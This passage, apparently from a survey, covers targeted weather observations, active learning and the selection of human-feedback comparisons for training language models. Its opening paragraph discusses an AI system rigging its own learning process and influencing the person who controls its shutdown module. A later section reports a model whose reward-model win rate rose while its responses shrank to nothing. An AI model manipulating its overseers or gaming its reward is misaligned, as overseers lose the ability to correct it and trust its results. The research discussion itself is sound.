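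There is also a conflict between preventing manipulation and allowing correction. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A process that nobody can influence needs its target defined in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", and any error would be as hard to correct as Carey's wrong sign. Carey's separate shutdown module would avoid part of this conflict because it lets people stop the system without relying on what the system learns from their answers, but the system could still influence the person who decides whether to use the module.

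## Weather trials in simulated atmospheres, on flights and with data withheld

Forecasters have tested targeted observations in simulated atmospheres, on real flights, and by rerunning past forecasts with some of the data left out. These trials measure how much good selection can help when taking a measurement can't influence the result.

### One extra observation over a simulated ocean

In a simulation, researchers know the true state of the atmosphere, so they can measure every error exactly. They can also replay the same weather with observations in different places, including places picked at random. The comparison with random places matters because extra data usually help somewhat wherever they come from.

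Lorenz and Emanuel (1998), in *Optimal Sites for Supplementary Weather Observations*, used a model with 40 sites spaced around a circle of latitude. The value $X_j$ at each site stands for some quantity such as temperature, and it changes according to

$$\frac{dX_j}{dt}=(X_{j+1}-X_{j-2})X_{j-1}-X_j+F$$

The first term carries weather from site to site, the second damps it, and $F$ supplies energy. With $F=8$ the weather is chaotic, and small errors double in about two days. Twenty of the sites are on land and report every six hours. The other twenty are at sea and have no routine observations, but every six hours a selection method may pick one of them for an extra reading.

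Always picking the same ocean site helped little, because each reading largely repeated the one before. Picking sites at random did much better. The best method ran 15 additional estimates of the weather, each using observations with slightly different errors, and measured at the site where these differed most from the main estimate. This is a form of ensemble spread. Over 25 simulated years, it halved the one-day error over land compared with random selection:

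| How the ocean site was chosen | Error after 1 day | After 3 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.97 | 2.03 | 4.48 |
| Pattern of error that grew most over the previous 10 days | 0.64 | 1.53 | 4.16 |
| Greatest disagreement among 15 extra estimates | 0.48 | 1.29 | 4.05 |

The advantage fades with time, and after ten days all the forecasts are close to 5.1, the error of a random guess.

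Lorenz and Emanuel also tried to improve the forecast for one particular place, the westernmost land site. They used adjoint sensitivity to find the ocean site that would most affect the forecast there. Targeting the seven-day forecast worked no better than random selection. Targeting the three-day forecast greatly improved the land site's one-day forecast but didn't improve its three-day forecast at all.

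They suggest two reasons. First, beyond about five days, the effect of a tiny change no longer predicts the effect of a large correction. Second, at shorter ranges, the method often picked the same site many times in a row, although earlier readings had corrected most of the error there. A system that chooses questions for their effect on a decision has to keep track of what earlier answers have settled.

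### Sparse and dense networks

Morss, Emanuel and Snyder (2001), in *Idealized Adaptive Observation Strategies for Improving Numerical Weather Prediction*, used a three-dimensional model with 2,112 possible observation sites and a data assimilation scheme similar to those in operation at the time. They tested two rules for choosing sites against fixed stations and randomly moving ones. The idealised rule was to observe wherever the forecast was actually most wrong, which nobody could know outside a simulation. The more realistic rule was to choose sites using the spread of a 13-member ensemble.

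The effect of selection depended heavily on how many observations the network already had. The table gives the average error of three-day forecasts, in the model's own units, after adding one observation to a network of 16 stations or two to a network of 64.

| Where the extra observations went | 16 stations, 1 added | 64 stations, 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.96 | 1.88 |
| Random places | 15.90 | 1.85 |
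| Fixed places | 12.99 | 1.79 |
| Largest ensemble spread | 9.95 | – |
| Largest true error | 4.63 | 1.64 |

In the sparse network, a single observation placed using ensemble spread cut the error by 38%, while a randomly placed one made almost no difference. With the dense network, no large errors remained, and even knowing exactly where the forecast was wrong brought only a small gain.

Morss and colleagues also tested networks in which a single rule placed every observation. When data arrived every 12 hours, errors fell steeply at about half as many observations under the idealised rule as under fixed or random placement. With data every three hours, the idealised rule needed a quarter as many observations as random placement and an eighth as many as fixed stations to reach the same low error. These savings depend on knowing the true errors. Using ensemble spread to choose the whole network,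 one site at a time, worked no better than random placement.

Using an ensemble of forecasts to choose observation sites worked better with three observations in a triangle around each site, because the ensemble usually identified the right region but not the exact spot. Having more than six extra forecasts in the ensemble brought little or no further benefit. Selection became less effective when sites were chosen further in advance, though it still beat random placement at lead times of one to three days, depending on the set-up. Each method's results varied so much from month to month that a short trial could easily have ranked the methods wrongly.

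Hamill and Snyder tested their covariance method in a similar model with no stations in the western third. The method scores each site by the total variance a measurement there should remove. On 20 separate days, they compared an extra observation at the highest-scoring site with one at a fixed site in the middle of the empty region. The observation at the highest-scoring site reduced the error more than four times as much on average, and it helped on 19 of the 20 days, compared with 15 for the fixed site. The simpler approach of measuring where the ensemble spread was largest led to similar sites and nearly the same expected gain.

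The result changed when they added an observation every 12 hours for 90 days. Choosing sites by ensemble spread then did no better than using the fixed site, while the covariance method still did somewhat better than both. Regular observations had removed the largest uncertainties, so a site's value depended more on how much a reading there revealed about other places, which spread alone doesn't measure.

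Their trial also shows that a single observation is a poor test of a method. In a separate check with observations at preset sites, 28% made the estimate of the atmosphere worse. Even when the simulated instruments made no errors, 12% did.

In the experiments by Morss and colleagues and by Hamill and Snyder, the forecasts came from the same equations as the simulated truth. Hamill and Snyder therefore regard their results as an upper bound on what targeting could achieve. Lorenz and Emanuel did give their forecast model a small fault, an energy supply that was 5% too weak. These simulations can test whether selection works when the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is roughly right, but not how often real forecasts meet that condition.

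### Choosing what to ask as well as where

Most targeting methods choose where to measure and assume that the instrument will return a number. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and Kuroki (2026), in *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation*, study yes-or-no questions instead, and choose both the place and the threshold. In flood reporting, one of their motivating cases, a resident may be unable to estimate the water's depth but can say whether it has passed a mark on a bridge pier or the top of a kerb. Each report takes effort, so the forecaster has to decide whom to ask and which mark to ask about.

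They assume that the chance of a "yes" rises smoothly as the true value $x$ passes the threshold $\theta$:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\theta)/\sigma}}$$

In this answer model, a larger $\sigma$ means more mistakes, and mistakes are most common when the water is close to the mark. The curve has the same shape as the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to model a fallible person with an off switch.

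The most direct of their scores imagines both answers to each question. If $V$ is the current total variance and $p$ is the chance of a "yes", the expected gain is

$$V-p\,V_{\text{yes}}-(1-p)\,V_{\text{no}}$$

For example, suppose four equally likely forecasts predict water levels of 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 metres at a bridge, so the variance is 0.625, and a resident there always answers correctly. Asking whether the water is above 2 metres leaves a variance of 0.0625 with either answer, a gain of 0.56. Asking about a mark at 1.25 metres leaves no variance after a "no" and 0.39 after a "yes", for an average gain of 0.33. Asking about 4 metres gains nothing, because every forecast predicts a "no". If all the forecasts agree about a second bridge, asking about any mark there also gains nothing.

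Working through both answers to every candidate question takes time, so Hashimoto and colleagues also developed scores that are faster to compute. One multiplies the forecast variance at a place by a measure of how close the threshold is to values that are plausible under the ensemble. Another uses greedy selection to avoid questions that overlap. They prove that the resulting set of questions achieves at least 63% of the best possible score, although the score only approximates the benefit.

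They first tested the method on Lorenz and Emanuel's 40-site model, this time with no routine observations and 12 questions per round, and then on a global wind model with 128 questions every six hours. In both tests, they compared three levels of choice. The lowest used fixed places and one fixed threshold, the next kept the places fixed but set each threshold at the middle of the current forecasts, and the highest chose both the places and the thresholds. The table gives the average errors, using each method's best setting for the 40-site model.

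| What the system chose | 40 sites, 12 questions | Global winds, 128 questions | Global winds, 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither place nor threshold | 3.73 | 0.93 | Unstable |
| Threshold only | 3.45 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| Place and threshold | 2.11 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

In the global model, 32 fully chosen questions gave a slightly smaller error than 128 questions with only the thresholds chosen. At a larger scale, 64 fully chosen questions matched 256 with only the thresholds chosen. In the 40-site model, a faster version of the expected-gain score was almost as accurate as the full calculation, with an error of 2.11 against 2.10, and took about an eighth of the time.

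These savings depend on a correction called inflation. An ensemble tends to become overconfident as it absorbs data, so forecasters usually widen its spread by a small factor after each update. Without inflation in the 40-site model, the ensemble's spread was only about a tenth of its actual error, so the system chose its questions using far too low an estimate of its own uncertainty. Choosing both place and threshold gave an error of 4.66, compared with 4.22 for fixed questions. Full selection did better than fixed questions only after moderate inflation.

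Hashimoto and colleagues didn't test random places, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing places well and how much from simply moving around. Moving around could account for much of it, since Lorenz and Emanuel found in a version of the same model that random ocean sites did much better than one fixed site. With fixed places in the 40-site model, thresholds drawn at random from the middle 80% of the forecast range did nearly as well as thresholds set at the midpoint, with a best error of 3.52 against 3.45.

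The simulated answers were also more convenient than real ones because a program generated them from exactly the answer model that the system assumed. In the global test, the 128 questions went to only about 50 places, so the system often asked about several thresholds at the same place, and each answer had its own independent error. A resident's errors might instead repeat from one threshold to the next. Doubling $\sigma$ roughly doubled the global model's error, from 0.19 to 0.40, though full selection remained the best method. The trial shows that choosing a question's wording along with its subject can save many questions when the answer model is right, but nobody has yet shown the same saving with flood reports from residents.

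### Flights over the Atlantic and Pacific

Forecasters first tested these ideas with real aircraft in the Fronts and Atlantic Storm-Track Experiment (FASTEX) in early 1997, using singular vectors to choose where to take extra observations. Several campaigns over the Pacific followed. *The value of targeted observations* (Buizza, 2007) summarises the campaigns from 1997 to 2003. The extra data improved most forecasts, but the average improvement was small, and the largest reductions in errors, such as sea-level pressure errors, were about 10–15%.

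According to Buizza, the design of these campaigns made it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from good targeting. Aircraft often couldn't reach the area a method had selected. The size of the target and the number of observations varied between flights. There were few cases, and forecasters tended to fly when they expected severe weather. Above all, nobody cleanly compared targeted flights with flights to random areas.

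The best-known early success came from the Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme in 1999. For *The effect of targeted dropsonde observations during the 1999 winter storm reconnaissance* (2000), Szunyogh, Toth and colleagues ran the US weather service's forecasting system twice over the whole campaign, once with the dropsonde data and once without. The data improved the forecasts in 18 of 25 cases, worsened them in five and made no clear difference in two. The largest errors in surface pressure fell by 10–20% on average.

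If the data had been equally likely to help or harm, and the cases were independent, at least 18 of the 23 clear results would be improvements in only about one in 190 campaigns. The flights therefore very probably helped. Both runs used the same atmosphere and differed only in the dropsondes, so the comparison measures the effect of the data directly. It doesn't test whether the selection method contributed to the improvement, since dropsondes released elsewhere over the Pacific might also have helped.

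Majumdar and colleagues tested the selection method, the ensemble transform Kalman filter (ETKF), by comparing its predictions with what happened on the flights of early 2000. The ETKF predicts how much a forecast should change when new data are added. The researchers sorted 242 dropsonde locations from 12 flight days into three groups by the size of the predicted change. The average squared change in the estimate of the atmosphere rose from each group to the next, as predicted. They then sorted 1,944 points in 30 verification regions into five groups and found the same pattern in the forecasts.

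The ranking therefore held, even though the predictions were too large by a factor of about 8 at the time of the measurements and 14 in the forecasts. Leaving out any single flight day or verification region changed the relationship only slightly. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that forecasters can correct the predictions by dividing them by a factor estimated from past flights.

Majumdar and colleagues sorted the points into groups because the filter predicts an average over many occasions, which a single outcome can't confirm or refute. The reduction in forecast error also increased with the size of the change in the forecast, but not linearly, so they fitted a curve to convert one into the other. The result is an estimate, with wide margins of error, of how much a planned flight will improve a forecast.

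### Removing data from past forecasts

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of real flights by experimenting on data they already have. In a data-denial experiment, they rerun past forecasts without some of the observations and measure how much worse the forecasts get. No aircraft has to fly, so they can study every day of a season and compare a target area with a random area of the same size.

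Buizza describes the largest such comparison, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran on 183 cases from warm and cold seasons. Every 12 hours, the researchers used singular vectors to choose a target area for the two-day forecast. They compared these targets with random areas covering the same number of grid points. For each area, they produced forecasts using either only the observations inside it or all the ocean observations except those inside it.

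The next table compares winter 2003–04 forecasts for North America that used different sets of observations from the Pacific. The error is in the forecast height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

| Pacific observations used | Average two-day error (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Random areas only | 23.2 |
| One fixed area, averaged from the winter's targets | 21.8 |
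| Targeted areas only | 19.9 |
| All except targeted areas | 18.1 |
| All except random areas | 17.1 |
| All | 17.0 |

With no other ocean data, observations in the targeted areas cut the error by 27.5%, compared with 15.7% for random areas. The targeted areas provided 72% of the benefit of observing the whole ocean, and the random areas provided 41%. A fixed area based on the winter's average targets provided 55%, so more than half of the targeted areas' advantage over random areas came from updating the target as the weather changed.

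The benefit was much smaller when the forecasters had all the other observations. Removing the observations in the targeted areas raised the error by 6.5%, compared with 0.9% for random areas. Buizza's text gives these losses as 4.0% and 0.5% because it divides them by the much larger error without any ocean data. By either measure, the targeted observations were still several times as valuable as the random ones, but the rest of the network supplied most of the same information.

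The advantage of selection also varied by region and season. For Europe in the same winter, adding data from targeted areas in the Atlantic cut the error by 19.1% when there were no other ocean data, compared with 14.9% for random areas. When all the other ocean data were included, removing the targeted areas raised the error by 3.0%, and removing the random areas raised it by 2.6%. For North America in summer, removing the random areas slightly improved the forecasts. Buizza suggests that singular vectors pick out more distinctive areas in winter, and notes that these calculations left out moisture, which matters more in summer.

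Targeted observations helped much more in some kinds of weather. When former tropical storms moved into the middle latitudes in August 2005, removing the targeted observations raised the two-day forecast error over Europe by 12.9%, while removing observations from random areas raised it by 2.1%. Buizza therefore recommends targeting continuously during such periods instead of flying whenever extreme weather seems possible, because the expected event often doesn't happen.

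A data-denial experiment can show what existing observations contribute, and if it compares selected observations with random ones, it can also show what selection adds. It gives less direct evidence about new observations. Buizza considers the loss measured when data are removed an upper bound on the average gain from adding similar data in the future. That bound wouldn't apply if a new instrument measured something the existing network doesn't.

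### Seven hundred and seventy-six dropsondes

By 2011, ensembles, satellites and assimilation methods had all improved since the first Pacific flights. *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather* (Hamill, Yang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the flights were still useful. Between January and March 2011, the programme made 98 flights and released 776 dropsondes on routes chosen with the ETKF. Hamill and colleagues ran ECMWF's forecasting system with and without the dropsonde data, alongside about ten million other observations.

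Hamill and colleagues found that adding dropsonde data did not significantly improve forecasts, in the statistical sense, either near the places the flights were meant to help or across North America. About as many forecasts got worse as got better. Cases that forecasters had marked as high priority did not obviously improve more than the others, and forecasts of rain and snow didn't improve significantly either. The scoring method may even have slightly favoured the runs with dropsondes at short ranges, because the estimate of the atmosphere they treated as the truth included the dropsonde data.

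The finding doesn't contradict the 1999 results, since the two studies tested different forecasting systems. Hamill and colleagues think the denser network and better assimilation are likely reasons for the change. They also suggest that a few dropsondes may have covered too little of the sensitive area. They don't regard the targeting method as the main problem, although the ETKF's assumptions differed from those of the system that used the data. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it included no flights to random places and no larger flights to the same targets.

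Fuel alone typically cost tens of thousands of dollars per flight. Hamill and colleagues proposed applying the same idea to satellites by scanning sensitive areas more often or using more of the data already collected there. This would make each extra observation cheaper and cover a far larger area. They also mention an early NASA analysis in which dropsondes from 2012 greatly reduced errors in one-day forecasts in several cases, though nobody had yet checked that result by withholding the data.

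After a suspension, the Pacific flights returned as Atmospheric River Reconnaissance, which sends aircraft to sample the long, narrow bands of water vapour that bring heavy rain and snow to the west coast of North America. The new programme concentrates on one kind of weather, which is similar in spirit to Buizza's recommendation.

### Lessons for testing models that ask questions

None of these trials involved a language model questioning a person. The suggestions below are inferences from the weather results.

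A developer could measure what answers contribute by rerunning tasks without them. Suppose an assistant asked a traveller three questions before booking a trip. The developer would repeat the task with the same request and background, withhold one answer, and see whether the assistant books a worse trip. Language models can respond differently to identical input, so each version would need several runs. As with dropsondes, some correct and well-chosen questions will make the result worse by chance, and only an average over many tasks can show whether asking helps.

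The developer would also need a standard for a good booking that doesn't depend on the answers being tested. If the traveller said "aisle" and the developer scores the booking by whether it has an aisle seat, the run with the answer will almost certainly score higher. Hamill and colleagues had a mild version of this problem when their estimate of the truth included the dropsonde data. The problem could be much worse for an assistant, because its question may have created the preference. The developer could instead ask the traveller about the booking after the trip, or use preferences recorded before the assistant asked anything.

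These reruns would also provide the data to correct the assistant's predictions. Suppose its past questions fall into three groups with average predicted values of 2, 5 and 20, and the reruns show actual values of 0.4, 1 and 4. The ranking is right, but the predictions are five times too high. Dividing them all by five would keep the ranking but could change whether the assistant should ask at all. If a question is worth asking only when its value exceeds 1, a question with a predicted value of 4 seems worth asking, but its corrected value is only 0.8. The correction might need updating whenever the model or the kind of task changes, since the forecasters' factor was 8 at one stage of the forecast and 14 at another.

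To test whether the selection method is useful, the developer would compare its questions with the same number of random ones. The random questions should be sensible, just as the random areas in the ECMWF study all lay over the relevant ocean. If that study had compared targeting only with using no ocean data, targeting would have seemed responsible for the whole 27.5% reduction, although random areas achieved more than half of it. The developer should also compare the method with a fixed list of questions, which many organisations would otherwise use. In Hashimoto and colleagues' test, a fixed list did better than full selection when the ensemble was overconfident. Before letting an assistant choose its own questions, a developer should therefore check how often it is wrong when it claims to be sure.

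Choosing questions well will probably help less when the assistant already knows a lot. An assistant with only a one-line request is like a forecaster with no data over the ocean, and one well-chosen question may improve the result a great deal. If it can also read the traveller's calendar, past bookings and earlier messages, many answers will repeat what it could have worked out. A developer who tests only on bare requests is therefore likely to overestimate how much the questions will help established users.

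## Experiments that count the human labels saved

Weather trials measure how much error an observation removes, while machine-learning researchers more often count labels. They compare how many labels a program needs to reach a given accuracy when it chooses the examples and when it draws them at random. They can do this without collecting new labels by using a dataset that people have already labelled.

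Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used the standard design. They set aside a fifth of each text-classification dataset for testing and hid the labels of the rest. A program began with the labels of a random 2.5% of these examples, then ran the usual active-learning loop, revealing the recorded labels one batch at a time. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels revealed gives one learning curve, and repeating the process with randomly chosen examples gives another. The horizontal distance between the curves at a given accuracy is the number of labels that selection saves.

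### The best case, and what spoils it

Suppose a program has to learn the highest fare a manager will approve. Requests are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, and the manager approves every fare below some limit and refuses every fare above it. The program asks about £500, then about £250 or £750 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range that could contain the limit. If the program then guesses the middle of the range, the share of requests it misjudges after $k$ answers is at most

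$$e = 2^{-(k+1)}$$

so the number of labels it needs grows like $\log_2(1/e)$.

With $n$ labelled fares chosen at random, the nearest one on each side of the limit is on average $1/n$ of the whole range away. Guessing halfway between those two gives an average error of about $1/(2n)$ of the range, so the number of labels needed to reach an average error of $e$ grows like $1/e$.

| Share of requests misjudged | Chosen labels (guaranteed) | Random labels (on average) |
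|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 13 | 5,000 |

Mistakes in the answers weaken this advantage. One wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the range. If the manager errs one time in five, independently each time, the program can ask each question 15 times and follow the majority, which is wrong only 0.4% of the time. Nine steps then take 135 labels. But the search asks most of its questions close to the limit, where the manager may hardly care either way. If answers there are right 60% of the time, the same reliability takes about 170 answers per step, and at 55% it takes about 690. Gaikwad proves that a learner can't avoid this kind of growth by deciding case by case when to ask. Random labels mostly fall far from the limit, where the answers are clear, so much of the advantage of choosing questions can disappear.

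A wrong assumption about the form of the answer does more damage. Suppose the limit is £400, but the manager also approves fares between £900 and £950 because those flights go to an important client. After a refusal at £500, the program never asks about a higher fare. It will misjudge 5% of requests however many labels it collects, and its data will not reveal the error. Five hundred random labels would include about 25 from the range it missed.

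### Early negative results

Lowell and colleagues tested three selection rules with three kinds of text classifier on four datasets. Classifiers trained on examples they had chosen themselves did better than those trained on random examples in 60.9% of the comparisons. At least one rule beat random selection for 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and number of labels. But developers have to pick a rule before they see the results, and to check whether it works they would also have to label randomly chosen examples, which uses up the labels the rule was supposed to save.

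The gains often vanished when a different classifier was trained on the chosen examples. It did better than with random examples in only 37.5% of the comparisons. In one task, separating objective statements from subjective ones, a type of neural network called an LSTM reached 86.7% accuracy with random examples, 87.6% with examples it had chosen, and 85.8% with examples chosen by another type of network. This matters because labelled data usually stay in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. Chosen examples did consistently help models find names in text, even when another model had chosen them.

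Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found a different reason that selection can fail for programs that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of selection methods did no better than random selection. The methods tended to pick groups of examples that the models couldn't learn, such as questions that required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it. The models stay uncertain about such examples, so the methods keep selecting more of them. When the researchers removed some of these examples from the pool, selection saved considerably more labels.

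### Choosing comparisons for training language models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

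One experiment used 92,858 comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. A program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label of the one it scored as most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Three scoring rules were tested, one based on the uncertainty of a single prediction and two based on an ensemble of reward models. None did significantly better than random selection.

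To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. They suspect the members were too alike, because all started from the same pretrained language model. The task also left limited room for improvement. A reward model of the same size trained on the whole dataset agreed with 62% of the human labels in the test set, while a coin toss would agree with 50%.

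*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a method that draws two plausible reward models at random and requests a comparison between the responses each scores highest. Using uncertainty to choose the comparisons significantly improved the reward model, but the language model that wrote the responses stayed fixed.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

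Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind later trained the language model as well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 reward models predicts which response a rater would choose from each of the 120 possible pairs. The program requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most. After every 64 labels, it updates both the reward models and the language model.

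In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", so the rater's choice shows which reading is better.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. The conventional method collects all its comparisons from the original model and trains only afterwards, so the tenfold saving combines the effects of selecting pairs and continually updating the model. Asghari and colleagues also tested continual updating with random pairs and concluded that both changes bring large gains. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this requires extrapolating the conventional method's curve from 200,000 labels, where the data end, to a billion.

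A reward model answered these queries in place of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. Its choices between responses had exactly the kind of randomness that the learning program assumed, and it was also used to evaluate the final results. The experiment shows that selecting queries can save many labels when the program's model of how raters answer has the right form. The saving might not be the same with people, who tire and whose standards can change from day to day.

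### Clear contrasts or close calls

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) test whether the most informative comparison is also the best one to train on. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models, used different rules to choose which two to compare, and had another language model judge each pair. They used each resulting dataset both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on standard tests.

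| Pair chosen for comparison | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are probably among the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good and one probably bad response | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model's response against a small one's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

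Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large expected difference in quality worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Active selection saved fewer labels for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without it. Asking about the most uncertain outcomes gave worse fine-tuning results than random selection. It gave slightly better reward models, but Melikidze and colleagues attribute differences of that size to chance.

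The method in the last row assumes that the larger model's response is better and uses no labels from the judge. It still achieved the highest score, so good queries may not fully explain the gain in fine-tuning. It did much worse with two other fine-tuning algorithms, and its data produced a poor reward model. Still, its score suggests that fine-tuning benefits from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one, even when the judge's choice is predictable. Such pairs may be useful for training, but they reveal almost nothing new about the judge's preferences. If a program is already 99% sure which response the judge will prefer, the answer provides at most 0.08 bits on average.

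*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, choosing pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because their outcomes are the most ambiguous. It aims to learn the reward model from few labels, and close calls can help with this if the rater can tell the responses apart. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) arranged comparisons as a Swiss tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records, and used estimated information gain to choose the pairs. On small budgets, this did significantly better than every other method they tested.

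### Random selection as a strong rival

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports little benefit from selecting which pairs to label when a language model writes both responses in each pair and learns from the labels as it goes. The method first picks the prompts with the most uncertain responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The researchers tested it on four models with up to seven billion parameters, using reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. The next table shows how often GPT-5-mini rated the trained model's response above the starting model's in tests of harmlessness.

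| Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

This method also favours large differences, so its failure seems to conflict with the results of Melikidze and colleagues. The results probably differ because 30 different models produce a much wider range of quality than repeated attempts by one model. When two responses are similar, a large predicted difference between them may be mostly prediction error.

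Selection did sometimes prevent a large drop in the model's general abilities. When Gemma-2B learned from two of the reward models, its average score on standard tests fell by 10 and 12 percentage points with random pairs but hardly changed with selected ones. Each average comes from only three runs, and scores varied enormously between them. Selection also took 20 times as long as random choice (181 seconds per cycle instead of 9), though this would matter less if a person needed several minutes to provide each label.

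One of these collapses shows how counting labels from an artificial judge can mislead. As Gemma-2B trained, its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to the reward model rose from 50% to over 70%. A learning curve based on that win rate would show improvement even though the model had stopped answering.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested selection rules against real human choices. The study replayed 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses, together with the verdicts of 17 AI judges. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels, and a selection rule chose 256 to 1,024 comparisons for a judge to label, so the rules saved judges' labels rather than human ones.

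Du and colleagues point out that selecting which comparisons to label can stop a judge's biases from canceling out. A judge might overrate long answers by 10 percentage points on coding questions and underrate them by 10 on casual ones. These errors cancel if the two kinds of question are equally common. If a selection rule makes 80% of the comparisons about coding, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points on average, and the reward model learns to score them higher. Their method estimates each judge's bias and prioritizes comparisons that help separate it from human preferences.

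| Selection rule | Loss relative to a human-based reference (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Bias-adjusted method | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The loss measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned reward differs from that implied by a reward fitted to earlier human votes. The bias-adjusted method reduced this loss by 59% compared with random selection, but its accuracy in predicting human choices was only 0.05 percentage points higher. It learned the biases from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and AI labels, far more than the number of human labels it used afterwards.

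### Why the results differ

The source of the labels explains part of the difference in savings. The sixfold and tenfold savings came from experiments with AI raters. Gleave and Irving and Du and colleagues both replayed people's choices between responses, and in both experiments selection barely improved the prediction of those choices. Human choices are noisier, and a rule that selects comparisons with uncertain outcomes tends to waste labels on ones people disagree about.

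Selection also needs an ensemble whose disagreement shows where new labels would help. Gleave and Irving's reward models differed mainly in their final layer and their training examples. Asghari and colleagues paired a small, fixed random network with a trainable one in each of their 100 reward models. Training can cancel the random network's effect where labels exist, but the models still disagree about responses unlike any labelled so far. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, found that model size and initialization had the most effect on performance. Some failures of selection may therefore come from a poor choice of starting model rather than from the selection rule.

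Batch size matters because a program can't learn from one label in a batch before choosing the next. If it takes the top-scoring examples together, many may be near-duplicates. Asghari and colleagues avoid some of this overlap by choosing only one pair for each prompt. They also note that updating the language model during training helps more when the updates are more frequent. A program that waits for thousands of labels before updating will use many of them to resolve uncertainty that the first few hundred would have resolved.

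Oh and colleagues think modern language models know so much from pretraining that randomly chosen comparisons are enough to steer them. This would match the weather trials, where extra observations helped less when the network was dense. But Asghari and colleagues also started from a capable pretrained model and found large gains from selection, so starting from a strong model doesn't by itself make selection useless.

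### What recorded labels leave out

A replay usually assumes that every label takes the same amount of time. Selected comparisons may take longer, because the program tends to pick difficult ones. If selection reduces the number of labels by a third but each one takes 50% longer, it saves no time. A replay is also limited to pairs that somebody has already compared. Gleave and Irving warn that this limit could lead to underestimating the benefit of selection, since a program that could write new pairs might find more informative ones.

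*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the value of a comparison also depends on who answers it. Some researchers therefore choose the comparison and the annotator together. A dataset with one recorded answer per comparison can't show what a better-informed annotator would have said.

In a replay, the labels are already recorded, so they do not get worse as the work goes on. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that simply copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers attributed this to labellers who, under time pressure, had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A selection rule that gave people one close comparison after another could encourage such shortcuts, but its learning curve in a replay would not show the effect.

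The questions may also change people's standards. Someone who has just compared twenty pairs that differ mainly in length may start judging everything by length. In a replay, the next label is the same whatever the program asked before, so the experiment can't detect this effect.

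## Tests of language models that question simulated users

Replaying recorded labels works only for questions that somebody has already answered, so to test a model that writes its own questions, researchers usually use a second program as the user. They give this simulated user a hidden object, profile or goal, which the model has to discover by asking questions. They then count how often the model succeeds and, in some tests, how many questions it needed.

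Many of these tests use the game 20 Questions, in which a player asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify something. The game is far simpler than a real task like booking a trip, but it has a clear right answer, and a program can play it thousands of times.

### Asking what separates the possible solutions

One method is to sample possible solutions and ask the question that divides them most evenly. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, apply it to guessing games and to programming. Suppose a user wants a function that searches for an item in a list. The function could return the item's position, every position where it occurs, or only whether it is there. The method works as follows:

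1. The model writes several programs that all fit the request.
2. It proposes a few questions, five in the tests.
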